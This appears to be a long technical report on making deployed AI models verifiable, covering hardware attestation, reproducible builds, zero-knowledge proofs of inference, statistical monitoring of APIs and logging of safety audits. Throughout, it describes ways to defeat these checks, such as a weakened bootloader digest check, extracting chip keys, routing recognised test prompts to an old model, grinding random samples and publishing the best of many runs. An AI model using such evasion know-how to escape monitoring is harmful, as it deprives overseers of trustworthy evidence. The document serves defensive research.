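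Model A's configuration digest should be treated as incomplete until someone has listed every input that reaches the machine after it starts. Measuring the file that contains the system prompt does not protect against changes if a later setting can replace the prompt.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. At first it used only servers with Apple's own chips. Apple promised to list the measurements of all the code running on these servers in an append-only log, and its devices refuse to send data to a server whose software is not listed. Apple also promised to publish every production software image within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant software updates were available, whichever came sooner.

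Under the 90-day rule, phones may use a version for up to three months before outsiders can examine it, so a harmful version might do damage in that time. Researchers can still check whether Apple keeps its promise to publish, because the digest is public from the start. They can see when an image is overdue and compare each published image with its digest, so Apple could not quietly replace a harmful version with a clean one for publication.

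Hess and colleagues also advised Meta to commit to a maximum delay and to have an outside reviewer vouch for any image it had to hold back. Meta has done part of this. It releases images as part of its normal process, except when they contain a security fix that a supplier wants kept secret temporarily. Those images are typically delayed by up to 90 days.

In October 2024 Apple released tools that let researchers download the images, check the log's consistency and run the software in a virtual machine on a Mac. It also published the source code of some components. Apple operates its own log, so outsiders or witnesses must save and compare checkpoints to expose a split view. An outside company signs WhatsApp's log, but the log provides no short proof that its history is intact.

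In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it was extending the system to Google's data centres, which use processors from Intel and NVIDIA and a security chip from Google. Because Apple does not control these machines, it keeps an append-only log of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker who stole signing keys from one would still need to defeat at least one other. Apple decides which software its devices trust and says it will publish all the binaries (compiled programs). It planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

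It is not clear whether Apple logs its model weights. In its announcement, Apple promised to publish binaries but did not mention weights. The research tools from 2024 ran demonstration models, which suggests Apple keeps the production weights private, although it could still log their digests. If it does not log the digests either, Apple could replace a model without leaving a trace in the log. It would be premature to cite Private Cloud Compute as a working log of model changes until Apple clarifies whether it logs the weights or their digests.

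### Reproducible builds

A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into the binary that a machine runs. A build is *reproducible* if anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same binary. Many builds are not, because compilers may insert dates or arrange files differently on different machines. When a build is reproducible, a researcher can read the source, compile it and compare the binary's digest with the one in the log. Otherwise, the researcher has to trust the company's claim that the binary was built from the published source.

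Critics can raise this objection to both systems, and Hess and colleagues support it with an example from WhatsApp. The bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system, compares the digests of the files it loads with the expected ones. At the time, Meta's engineers compiled it by hand and stored it where a single engineer could replace it. A dishonest engineer could substitute a version that compared only the first 4 bytes of each digest instead of all 32. That version would behave normally in every test and would enter the log as part of a routine update.

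The engineer would then need a malicious start-up file whose digest began with the same 4 bytes. Four bytes have 2^32 possible values, so the search would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which an ordinary computer could make. Finding a file that matched all 32 bytes would be infeasible. The altered bootloader would be visible to anyone who checked the log, but probably nobody would notice the change.

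Meta replied that it had set up automatic builds that record which source each binary came from, and that it was working to make them reproducible. It also moved part of the system to an open-source program for running language models. Trail of Bits accepted that these measures help Meta's staff detect tampering but leave outsiders dependent on Meta's build system, so the finding remained only partly resolved.

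Companies that publish binaries could also argue that researchers can analyse them directly. Such analysis examines what actually runs, and can find faults that a compiler introduced and the source lacks. But it is slow, and system images can change as often as every week, so few people will repeat it for each version. Reproducible builds let reviewers concentrate on the lines of source that changed. Bakos Lang and colleagues are right that full verification requires open source code and reproducible builds for everything, but few AI developers are likely to open all their code. A practical compromise for Model A would be to publish reproducible source for the loader, the attestation software and the program that assembles the prompt, because these determine whether the log describes what runs. The scheme cannot cover model weights, since a second training run would not reproduce them.

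### What attestation leaves open

This arrangement depends on secrets inside chips, which people with physical access can sometimes extract. Researchers have done this cheaply with two older generations of AMD's server processors by disturbing the voltage at the right moment. On the later of the two, they could also derive the keys for future firmware versions, so an update would not have restored security. Hess and colleagues therefore recommended a newer generation, for which nobody had published such an attack at the time. In April 2026, Trail of Bits referred to recently published physical attacks on AMD's protection and on Intel's equivalent. Apple now uses Intel's in Google's data centres.

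Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that the phone would have accepted a stolen key from any of the millions of AMD processors sold each year, not just from Meta's machines. An attacker could have bought a processor, extracted its key at home and signed false reports about which software was running. The attacker would still have needed to compromise part of Meta's network to intercept users' requests. AMD also keeps the secrets it uses to derive every chip's key, so a breach at AMD could have the same effect. The keys' certificates last seven years, and AMD cannot revoke them individually.

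A log of approved chips, which Meta and Apple both now keep, reduces this danger because it lets the phone or an outside monitor detect a report from an unknown processor. But a chip listed in Meta's log may still be compromised, because someone could have tampered with it before Meta first enrolled the machine and recorded the processor's identity. Trail of Bits advised Meta to keep a documented chain of custody, lock the servers in sealed cases and cut the power if anyone opens them. An AI developer that runs its own data centre has the best opportunity for such tampering, and outsiders can't see whether these precautions are in place.

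Flaws in a chip's firmware are another weakness, though AMD's design helps with known ones. Each chip derives its signing key partly from its firmware versions, so an app can accept only a key that requires repaired firmware. This worked for a flaw that let attackers forge AMD's signature on updates loaded while a processor was running. The key depends on updates loaded before the processor starts, and those use a different signature that the flaw did not affect. But a machine that an attacker controls through an undiscovered flaw will still pass attestation.

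Even flawless hardware can confirm only that a machine runs the code in the log, not that the code is harmless. Trail of Bits judged WhatsApp by a standard of "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run as long as somebody is likely to find it later. That requires someone to inspect the code and the company to make inspection possible. WhatsApp's optional web search shows why inspection matters. When a prompt requires current information, the model writes a search query based on the prompt and sends it, unencrypted, to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, shows the queries to the user and lets users turn the feature off. The software that does this can be in the log and pass every check, so a user would not learn from a valid attestation alone that some information leaves the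 protected machine.

The company that runs the service also makes the app that performs all these checks. WhatsApp's source code is not public, and Bakos Lang and colleagues note that verifying the app's behaviour would take considerable work. If an update removed the check for a proof of logging, the servers could run any software and the log would look the same. A developer that ties its service to a log should therefore also log the app's releases and let independent programs connect to the service and perform the same checks.

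## Checking which model answered without trusting the hardware

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. Two other kinds of evidence do not depend on the chip. A developer can supply a mathematical proof with an answer, or outsiders can use statistics to compare a service's answers over time.

### How a proof of inference works

*Inference* means running a trained model to get an answer. In *provable inference*, the developer first logs a commitment to the model's weights, which for Model A could go in entry 4. The developer can then give the user a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. The user checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer, and learns nothing else about the weights.

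Checking has to be much cheaper than running the model again, and random tests make this possible. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of weights by lists of numbers. Suppose that one step multiplies the table W by the list x and that the developer reports the result y. A checker can pick a list of random numbers, r, and compare two single numbers:

`r · y = ( r · W ) · x`

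The two sides always agree if y is correct, but if any number in y is wrong, they agree for only one in p choices of r, where p is the number of values the arithmetic allows. Recent systems use 64-bit arithmetic, so a wrong result would pass about once in 18 billion billion attempts. The full protocols apply such tests to committed data, so the user never sees W. They compute the random numbers by hashing the developer's commitments, which stops the developer from choosing an r that hides an error.

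A user also needs to get the commitment from someone other than the service. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that a customer who accepts the commitment from the company under scrutiny has no independent basis for identifying the model. The company could commit to a cheap model and then correctly prove that this model answered. A log with witnesses ensures that everyone sees the same commitment. An auditor can then include that commitment in its report, so users know the proofs concern the weights the auditor tested.

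### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes uses such as catching a reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker who tampers with the output.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, using a version that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the network, about 17 billion weights. The amount of proving work depends on those 17 billion weights rather than all 400 billion, which is one reason FlashProve is fast.

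Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a user can check it in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve, running on one H100 data-centre graphics processor, proves 24 requests together in just under four minutes. That is about 110 tokens per second. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). But FlashProve still uses about 72 times as much processor time as vLLM, a common program for running models, and 94 times as much at the heaviest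 load tested. These ratios compare proving with reading a prompt. Generating text usually takes more processor time per token, so the ratio for a whole conversation would be lower.

At this speed, one H100 would take almost five years to use up a commitment, and a thousand would take two days. The developer would then have to commit to the same weights again, and the log would need an entry to explain that the model had not changed.

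FlashProve covers much less than a served system. It handles only mixture-of-experts models and at most 1,024 tokens of text, which a long system prompt could fill. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Infobae notes that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. It also cannot keep a system prompt secret from the person checking the proof. For Model A, FlashProve could therefore help verify the weights in entry 4 but not the filter threshold in entry 3. It could help verify the prompt in entry 5 only if the developer disclosed it.

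The team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that a false claim cannot pass the protocol except with negligible probability. Anthropic cautions that the paper, the Lean version and the code people run may not match exactly. The fast checking program agreed with the one verified in Lean on every test proof.

### Why ordinary answers fail the check

FlashProve's main limitation is that it proves an integer version of the model, whereas most services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the steps. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down to 100. Adding the two 0.4s together first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and on how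 many requests they are handling, so the same model can give slightly different results, while the random tests above need a single exact answer.

Anthropic compared the integer version with 192 replies from conventional software, and Ticong reports that none matched the integer version's preferred token at every position. Even a low rate of disagreement can explain this. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that the preferred tokens of FlashProve's version and the 16-bit model differ at 6.8% of positions in one set of test texts and 9.4% in another. If differences occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match completely about once in 1,100 attempts.

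An honest developer that serves the ordinary version would therefore fail an exact check almost every time. FlashProve has a looser option that accepts tokens the integer version did not rank first, within limits that the person checking can set. But passing this check does not establish how the text was generated, and a closely related model might also pass. Many of the changes recorded in a log of AI changes are between closely related models, so the looser check might not detect them.

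### Sable and FlashProve-Next

Solberg's own system, Sable, avoids the mismatch by having the developer serve the integer version, so users get answers from a somewhat different model. For Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's top-ranked token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. Accuracy need not suffer much, since the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Safety behaviour could still change, so a developer that switched would need to log the new number format and run new safety tests.

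Sable proves the whole reply, including where it ends and any random sampling choices, which depend partly on a number the user supplies. FlashProve does not check sampling and would accept a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one. Proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, and Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with the integer version.

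Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Each reveals some numbers from inside the computation, and Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. A service publishing 1,000 proofs a day would reach that total in under three weeks. Sable is therefore better suited to open models, where anyone can also recompute the commitment from the published weights and compare it with the log.

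*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, does not change the service's normal arithmetic. The developer first commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule together, which comes much closer to the configuration digest in Model A's log. The model then answers normally while the software records intermediate results. Afterwards, the developer commits to this record and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within the expected rounding error. In tests on five models, the rounding limits wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million honestly computed pieces.

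By default, the system is designed to catch an answer if at least half of its computation or half of its tokens are wrong. Each sampled piece then has at least an even chance of exposing the fault, so the probability that k samples all miss it is at most 0.5^k. Seven samples would be enough for 99% confidence if the developer had only one attempt. But a developer could prepare many versions of a proof in private and publish one whose random selection missed the faults. Song therefore takes 105 samples from each of three groups, which leaves the developer a negligible chance of cheating successfully even after 2^64 attempts.

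A developer could get almost half of the computation wrong on every answer and still pass. Song defends this threshold by arguing that the usual ways of saving money affect nearly all of the computation. For example, routing a request to a cheaper model makes every piece of it wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, about 6.6 times as many.

That defence is weaker when the concern is a change in behaviour. The safeguard that Anthropic first planned for Claude Fable could have used a steering vector. If a developer applied one at a single layer, the later layers would correctly process the altered activations, so only the pieces near that layer would fail, probably far fewer than half in a model with dozens of layers. Changing a few tokens can also reverse the meaning of an answer. FlashProve-Next would be much better at catching an altered system prompt,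 because every proof checks the committed prompt in full.

The method is also far from working on large models. Song produced full proofs for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and proving took about 103 times as long as generating the answer. For a model with 4 billion weights, the tests used only a few samples. Song suggests reducing the computation by proving only about 1% of answers, chosen at random.

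### Spot checks that the developer cannot foresee

A small random sample can reveal a surprisingly rare substitution. If a fraction s of answers comes from another model and each proof reliably exposes a substituted answer, the chance that k random checks find at least one is:

`1 − (1 − s)^k`

With s at 1% and k at 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. To keep the same confidence for rarer substitutions, an auditor needs roughly 3/s checks. The table also lists the proving time on one H100 and the total proof size at FlashProve's measured rates.

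| Share of answers from another model | Checks for 95% confidence | Proving time | Size of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 minutes | 0.5 GB |
| 1% | 299 | 46 minutes | 5.6 GB |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 8 hours | 56 GB |
| 0.03% | About 10,000 | 26 hours | 190 GB |

The last row uses the share of traffic that Anthropic expected Fable's hidden safeguard to affect. Even at that share, the cost is small for a large developer.

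These figures hold only if the developer cannot foresee which answers the auditor will check. If it could, it would use the right model for those answers and the cheaper one for the rest. The developer of Model A could rule this out by building a Merkle tree of each day's answers and getting witnesses to sign the root before a public source of random numbers selects 300 answers. The developer would then have to supply a proof for each selected answer by a deadline, and each missing proof would count as a failure.

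The check would be much weaker if the developer's data determined the sample. A sample of 300 misses a 1% substitution about one time in 20, so the developer could rearrange the tree about 20 times and expect to find a sample that misses it. Song describes a system, SLP, in which this kind of search takes 12.5 milliseconds.

Each proof also has to cover enough of the answer to reveal a substituted model. FlashProve's default proof checks one token, and another model would often have chosen the same token. If the two models agreed on 90% of tokens, a proof would expose only one substituted answer in ten, and 300 proofs would have a 26% chance of finding a substitution. Auditors should insist on checking every token, which made no measurable difference to speed in Anthropic's tests. The developer would then have to serve the integer version, or the auditor would have to accept the looser check.

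Random sampling is also poor at finding a change aimed at a few people. If all the substituted answers went to one customer among thousands, a sample of answers from the whole service would probably miss them, but that customer could detect the substitution by checking a single answer. Users should therefore be able to request proofs of their own past answers.

### Rerunning answers with the weights

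An auditor that holds the weights can check an answer by running the model again, which takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. The developer could give the auditor the weights under a confidentiality agreement. *TOPLOC* records fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates text, so that another party can later check whether the model or the prompt was altered. The fingerprints use 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the check tolerates normal rounding differences. DiFR, a related method from 2025, distinguishes a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly.

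*Maverick* (2026), a separate system from Meta's model of the same name, lets the user's device do the checking. The device stores short random combinations of the weights, like r · W in the formula above, and the server does no work beyond the inference. For Llama 4, whose weights are about 400 gigabytes, the device stores 3.3 gigabytes.

For Model A, rerunning a random sample of answers would be the most practical check today, because it works with the arithmetic the service already uses. Users would have to trust the auditor, who would need to see the system prompt and the sampled conversations.

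### Testing an API from outside

Outsiders can still send the same prompts to a service at different times and compare the answers without the developer's help. Suppose a monitor asked Model A a borderline question about medicines 1,000 times on 6 April and got a useful answer 440 times. After the system prompt changed on 7 April, the monitor repeated the test and got 520 useful answers. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 3,000 tests.

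A similar approach works on whole texts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compares two collections of answers and calculates how likely the difference between them would be if both came from the same model. It tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found 11 whose answers differed from those of the published weights. More recent tests can detect a single step of fine-tuning if the service returns token probabilities, but can miss 8-bit compression if they have only text.

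Testing a closed model requires comparing its outputs with a sample from the logged model, which outsiders can get only from the service itself. They can therefore detect that Model A has changed since 6 April, but not confirm that it matched the log that day. Auditors with direct access to the model can help by collecting a reference sample and publishing it with their report.

Partial changes are also harder to detect with statistical tests. If only 10% of requests had reached the new prompt in the example, the expected difference would have shrunk to 0.8 points. The monitor would have needed 100 times as many requests for equally strong evidence, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the share affected. Song cites research that found model equality testing failed when 20% or less of the answers came from a substitute model. A developer could also recognise the test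 prompts and send them to the old model.

A monitor that runs one test a day with a 1% false-alarm rate can expect three or four false alarms a year from an unchanged model. If it tests 50 questions separately each day at the same rate, it can expect about 180. Repeating a test after an alarm removes most of these, but not those caused by new hardware or serving software, which can cause small, lasting differences in the output. The monitor can't tell these differences from a change in the model, but it can check the log for an entry matching the date of the alarm and ask the developer for an explanation if there is none.

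Even a real difference is easy to misinterpret. In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of prime numbers that GPT-4 identified as prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that ChatGPT had become worse.

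The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had shown a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime. When they also tested composite numbers, they found that the March version mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly guessed "composite", so neither was good at the task. In the programming test, the June version had added formatting marks around its code, and the study counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was correct. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and reported a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%, which suggests a real decline on that task, but a much smaller one than the original figures implied.

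Users would have learned from a log entry for the June version when the model changed and perhaps why, but researchers would still have needed to work out what the change meant. Outside tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to investigate. Model A's monitors should follow up an unexplained alarm by asking for proofs or for an auditor to rerun some answers.

The table's figures for the slowdown from secure hardware come from Song's summary of tests on an H100, where throughput fell by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one.

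| Method | What users have to trust | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | The chipmaker, and that nobody has extracted the chip's keys | Every file and setting that the hardware or loader measures | About 3% to 15% of throughput |
| FlashProve | The cryptography, the checking software and the source of the commitment | The weights, in an integer version, for up to 1,024 tokens | 72 to 94 times the processor time of reading the text |
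| Sable | The same | A whole reply from an integer version; safe only for open weights | 41 to 50 times the time of running the model |
| FlashProve-Next | The same, and the published rounding limits | Weights, prompts and sampling, with almost half of the computation allowed to be wrong | About 103 times the time of running a small model |
| Rerunning answers | An auditor that holds the weights | Sampled answers from the normal service | About one extra run for each answer checked |
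| Statistical tests | The reference sample, and that the service treats testers like other users | Changes in behaviour large or common enough to measure | From a few requests to many thousands, plus investigating false alarms |

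## Recording safety evaluations and audits

Users need test results to judge whether a particular configuration of Model A is safe, because proof that the configuration answered a question does not show that it is. These results must be recorded so that an outsider can still interpret them years later.

### What an audit entry has to fix

"Model A failed 5% of its safety tests" means little without the number of attempts per request and the rule for counting failures, because it can describe very different systems. Suppose each dangerous request has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer each time it is sent. An auditor who sends each request once will report a failure rate of about 5%. An auditor who sends each request ten times, and counts a failure if any answer is harmful, will report about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

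Entry 6 of Model A's log, the outside audit, fixes these details and several others:

| Field | Value in entry 6 |
|---|---|
| Configuration tested | 5c48…, as entry 5 left it |
| Evidence for that digest | Attestation from the machines that answered |
| Test set | U, version 2: 500 dangerous requests drawn at random from a private pool; commitment e41d… |
| Settings and attempts | Settings of the consumer app; one attempt per request |
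| Grading | Two people, following rules with digest 77b0… |
| Dates of the test | 13 to 17 April 2026 |
| Run by | An independent testing company |
| Paid by | The developer |
| Access | Answers only; no weights, filter scores or internal activations |
| Result | Harmful answers to 25 of 500 requests (5%) |
| Not tested | Other languages than English, long conversations, tools |
| Other runs | None, according to the auditor |
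| Signature | The auditor's, over every field above |

The auditor has to sign the entry, because if only the developer signed, it could leave out the untested areas or round the result in its own favour. The commitment to the test set lets the auditor keep the requests private now and show later which ones it used.

Many auditors use a language model to grade answers, and a different grader can produce a different failure rate. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designs a record for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. It contains the signed output and digests of the original document, the cleaned-up version the model read, the model, and the scoring rules. An audit entry needs the same information about an automated grader. Bicakci claims only that the record shows what the agency ran, not that the evaluation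 was fair or correct.

### How the rollback made the audit stale

Two days after entry 6, the rollback in entry 7 changed the configuration digest from 5c48… back to 91de…, the digest of a configuration the auditor had never tested. An app that displays "independently audited" beside Model A should compare the two digests and automatically remove the label if they differ.

The auditor measured refusals, and the developer had introduced the newer prompt to change what Model A refuses. This weakens any argument that the audit is close enough because the weights, filters and four other parts of the system are the same. The old prompt may well be safer, because it made the model refuse more questions about medicines, but nobody has tested that with the compressed weights and the looser filter.

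Entry 6 is still good evidence about answers that users received between 7 and 22 April, for instance in a dispute over harmful advice given on the 15th. The auditor could have tested the previous prompt at the same time, since developers often roll back to the last version and a second run of 500 requests would have taken little extra work.

### Reporting the best of twenty runs

Entry 6 says that there were no other runs, but a reader has only the auditor's word for it. This matters because chance alone moves the result. With a true failure rate of 5% and 500 randomly drawn requests, the standard deviation is about one percentage point:

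`√( 0.05 × 0.95 / 500 ) ≈ 0.0097`

A developer can exploit this variation by running the test repeatedly and publishing only the best result. If the results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of 20 results averages 1.87 points below the true rate.

| Runs | Average of the best result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.5% |

The usual 95% confidence interval around a result of 3.1% would run from about 1.6% to 4.6%. That range would exclude the true rate, even though every number in the published report was correct.

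The gain is smaller when a developer tests 20 related variants of a model on the same questions, since they tend to fail on the same ones. If all the variants are equally safe and each pair of scores has correlation ρ, the best result averages:

`5 − 1.87 × √( 1 − ρ )`

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured a correlation of 0.46 in one family of fine-tuned models, which would give 3.6% here. When they allowed for variation between whole subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92, which would give 4.5%. In their scenarios, 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent tries. An outsider normally knows neither the number of variants nor the correlation, so Yang and Chen calculate, for each assumed correlation, how many hidden variants there could be before a published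 lead lost statistical support. Of the 394 claims they examined that one model beat the next on a public leaderboard, 391 lacked statistical support even before any allowance for selection.

Logging each run before it starts reveals the number of tries. The advance entry lists the configuration, the commitment to the test set, the number of attempts, the grading rules and a deadline. A later entry gives the result or the reason the tester abandoned the run. A developer that wanted to advertise 3.1% would leave 19 other registrations in the log. Anyone could average the 20 results and get within about half a point of the true rate. A monitor could also flag any run that passed its deadline without a result.

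A developer could still run tests privately and register only the one it expected to pass. To prevent this, the auditor should withhold the questions until it sees an inclusion proof for the registration, and should draw new questions each time. On new questions, a variant that had looked best by luck would average 5% again.

Imamura (2026) similarly concludes in *Attestable Audit* that a signed result from an audit run inside secure hardware shows that one audit had one outcome, not that "no audit ever failed". Imamura therefore advises people who rely on audits to specify the tests they require, so that developers cannot choose which certificates to present.

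### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version" (Willison, 2025), which was different from the model that people could download. In a statement that Willison also reprints, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the tested model to appeal to human voters.

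LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team used different models for different benchmarks.

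If a digest of the tested model had appeared beside its LMArena score, anyone could have downloaded Maverick's public weights, computed their digest, and immediately seen that the two digests differed.

Meta had also tested many versions that it never released. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the month before the launch and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. How much a developer gains from this is disputed. Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked at Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The paper also simulates the gain from choosing the best variant, but reports about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

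LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the identical copies differed by no more than the margin of error, and that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between models. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. LMArena is right that new votes remove the luck, for the same reason that new questions do. But Willison objected that the unpublished scores would also have shown how well companies were doing at building useful models. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, which would also have settled the argument about the size of the gain.

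The leaderboard, since renamed Arena, has tightened some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that launches a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Scores from before a release count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several private variants. For open models, Arena could replace the written confirmation with a digest that anyone can check.

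### Attestable Audits

A developer may refuse to hand its weights to an auditor, and the auditor may refuse to show the developer its questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, resolve this by having both parties send encrypted files to an enclave, a protected environment of the kind that WhatsApp and Apple use. The design has three steps:

1. **Prepare the model.** If the model is too large for the enclave, the enclave compresses it and signs a statement linking the digests of the full and compressed versions. This step is optional.
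2. **Run the audit.** The developer uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test, outputs a single overall result and signs a statement linking it to the digests of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log.
3. **Answer users.** Another enclave fetches the statements from the log and loads the model only if its digest matches. With each answer, the user gets a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

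The paper sets six security goals for this process:

| Goal | How the design meets it |
|---|---|
| Identify the model | Signed statements contain the digest of the weights |
| Identify the audit | The result belongs to one version of the test code and questions |
| Keep both parties' secrets | Only the enclave can decrypt the weights and the questions |
| Let outsiders inspect the process | The enclave's software, build scripts and digests are public |
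| Keep nothing between users | Each session starts with empty memory and no permanent storage |
| Authenticate answers | Each answer comes with its own signed statement |

Anyone who copies the design should check that the enclave signs the audit result. According to the paper's explanation, it does, but in the pseudocode for the audit step, the enclave signs only the digests of the model and the test. If the pseudocode were implemented as written, someone could attach a different result to a genuine signature.

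Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (toxic requests and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards). They compared the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a graphics processor running the uncompressed model.

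| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

An audit that produced 500 answers of 200 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics processor. The paper's main cost figure, 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Most of the extra cost comes from running a language model without a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version with suitable chips to cost about five times as much as ordinary inference.

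The preparation step is the weakest part of the design. It would let a developer deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one, which Schnabl and colleagues call a valid approximation. Compression can change what a model refuses, and in the prototype the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU, although a shorter context also contributed. The toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% represent 12 and 13 of 500 answers, too few to show whether the approximation is valid. For Model A, an audit of the 8-bit weights in entry 4 should not count as an audit of the 16-bit weights in entry 0.

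An enclave's signature can also lose its value as evidence later. Imamura cites an attack that extracts signing keys from current secure processors with less than $1,000 of equipment, and recommends that a neutral company host the audit machines. When a chipmaker revokes a vulnerable version, audit statements signed under it stop passing verification. The developer then has to repeat the audit on repaired hardware, which is possible only if someone has kept the exact weights and the test set.

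### A proprietary model and a private benchmark

In *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues reported using the idea on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They tested it on prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second private test on content harmful in that country.

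The test used an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in secure mode. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for this mode. The slow parts were legal agreements and code review. The test was a considerable advance on a 2024 pilot, which had used five rows of test data and GPT-2, by then a five-year-old model.

The two sides were not equally protected. The method normally lets each party inspect the other's code or confirm that hidden parts call only approved functions, which cannot send data out. Removing Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted code it could not fully inspect. Outsiders cannot rebuild the operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The security argument depends on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not colluding against the user. Google was both the cloud provider and the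 company whose model was being tested, and it employed half of the paper's authors. A log entry for this audit should include these facts in its fields for access and for who ran the test.

### Zero-knowledge audits

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the secure hardware. The developer commits to its weights, runs the test and proves that those weights produced the result. In an early version, described in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), the proof hid the weights but revealed the general type of model.

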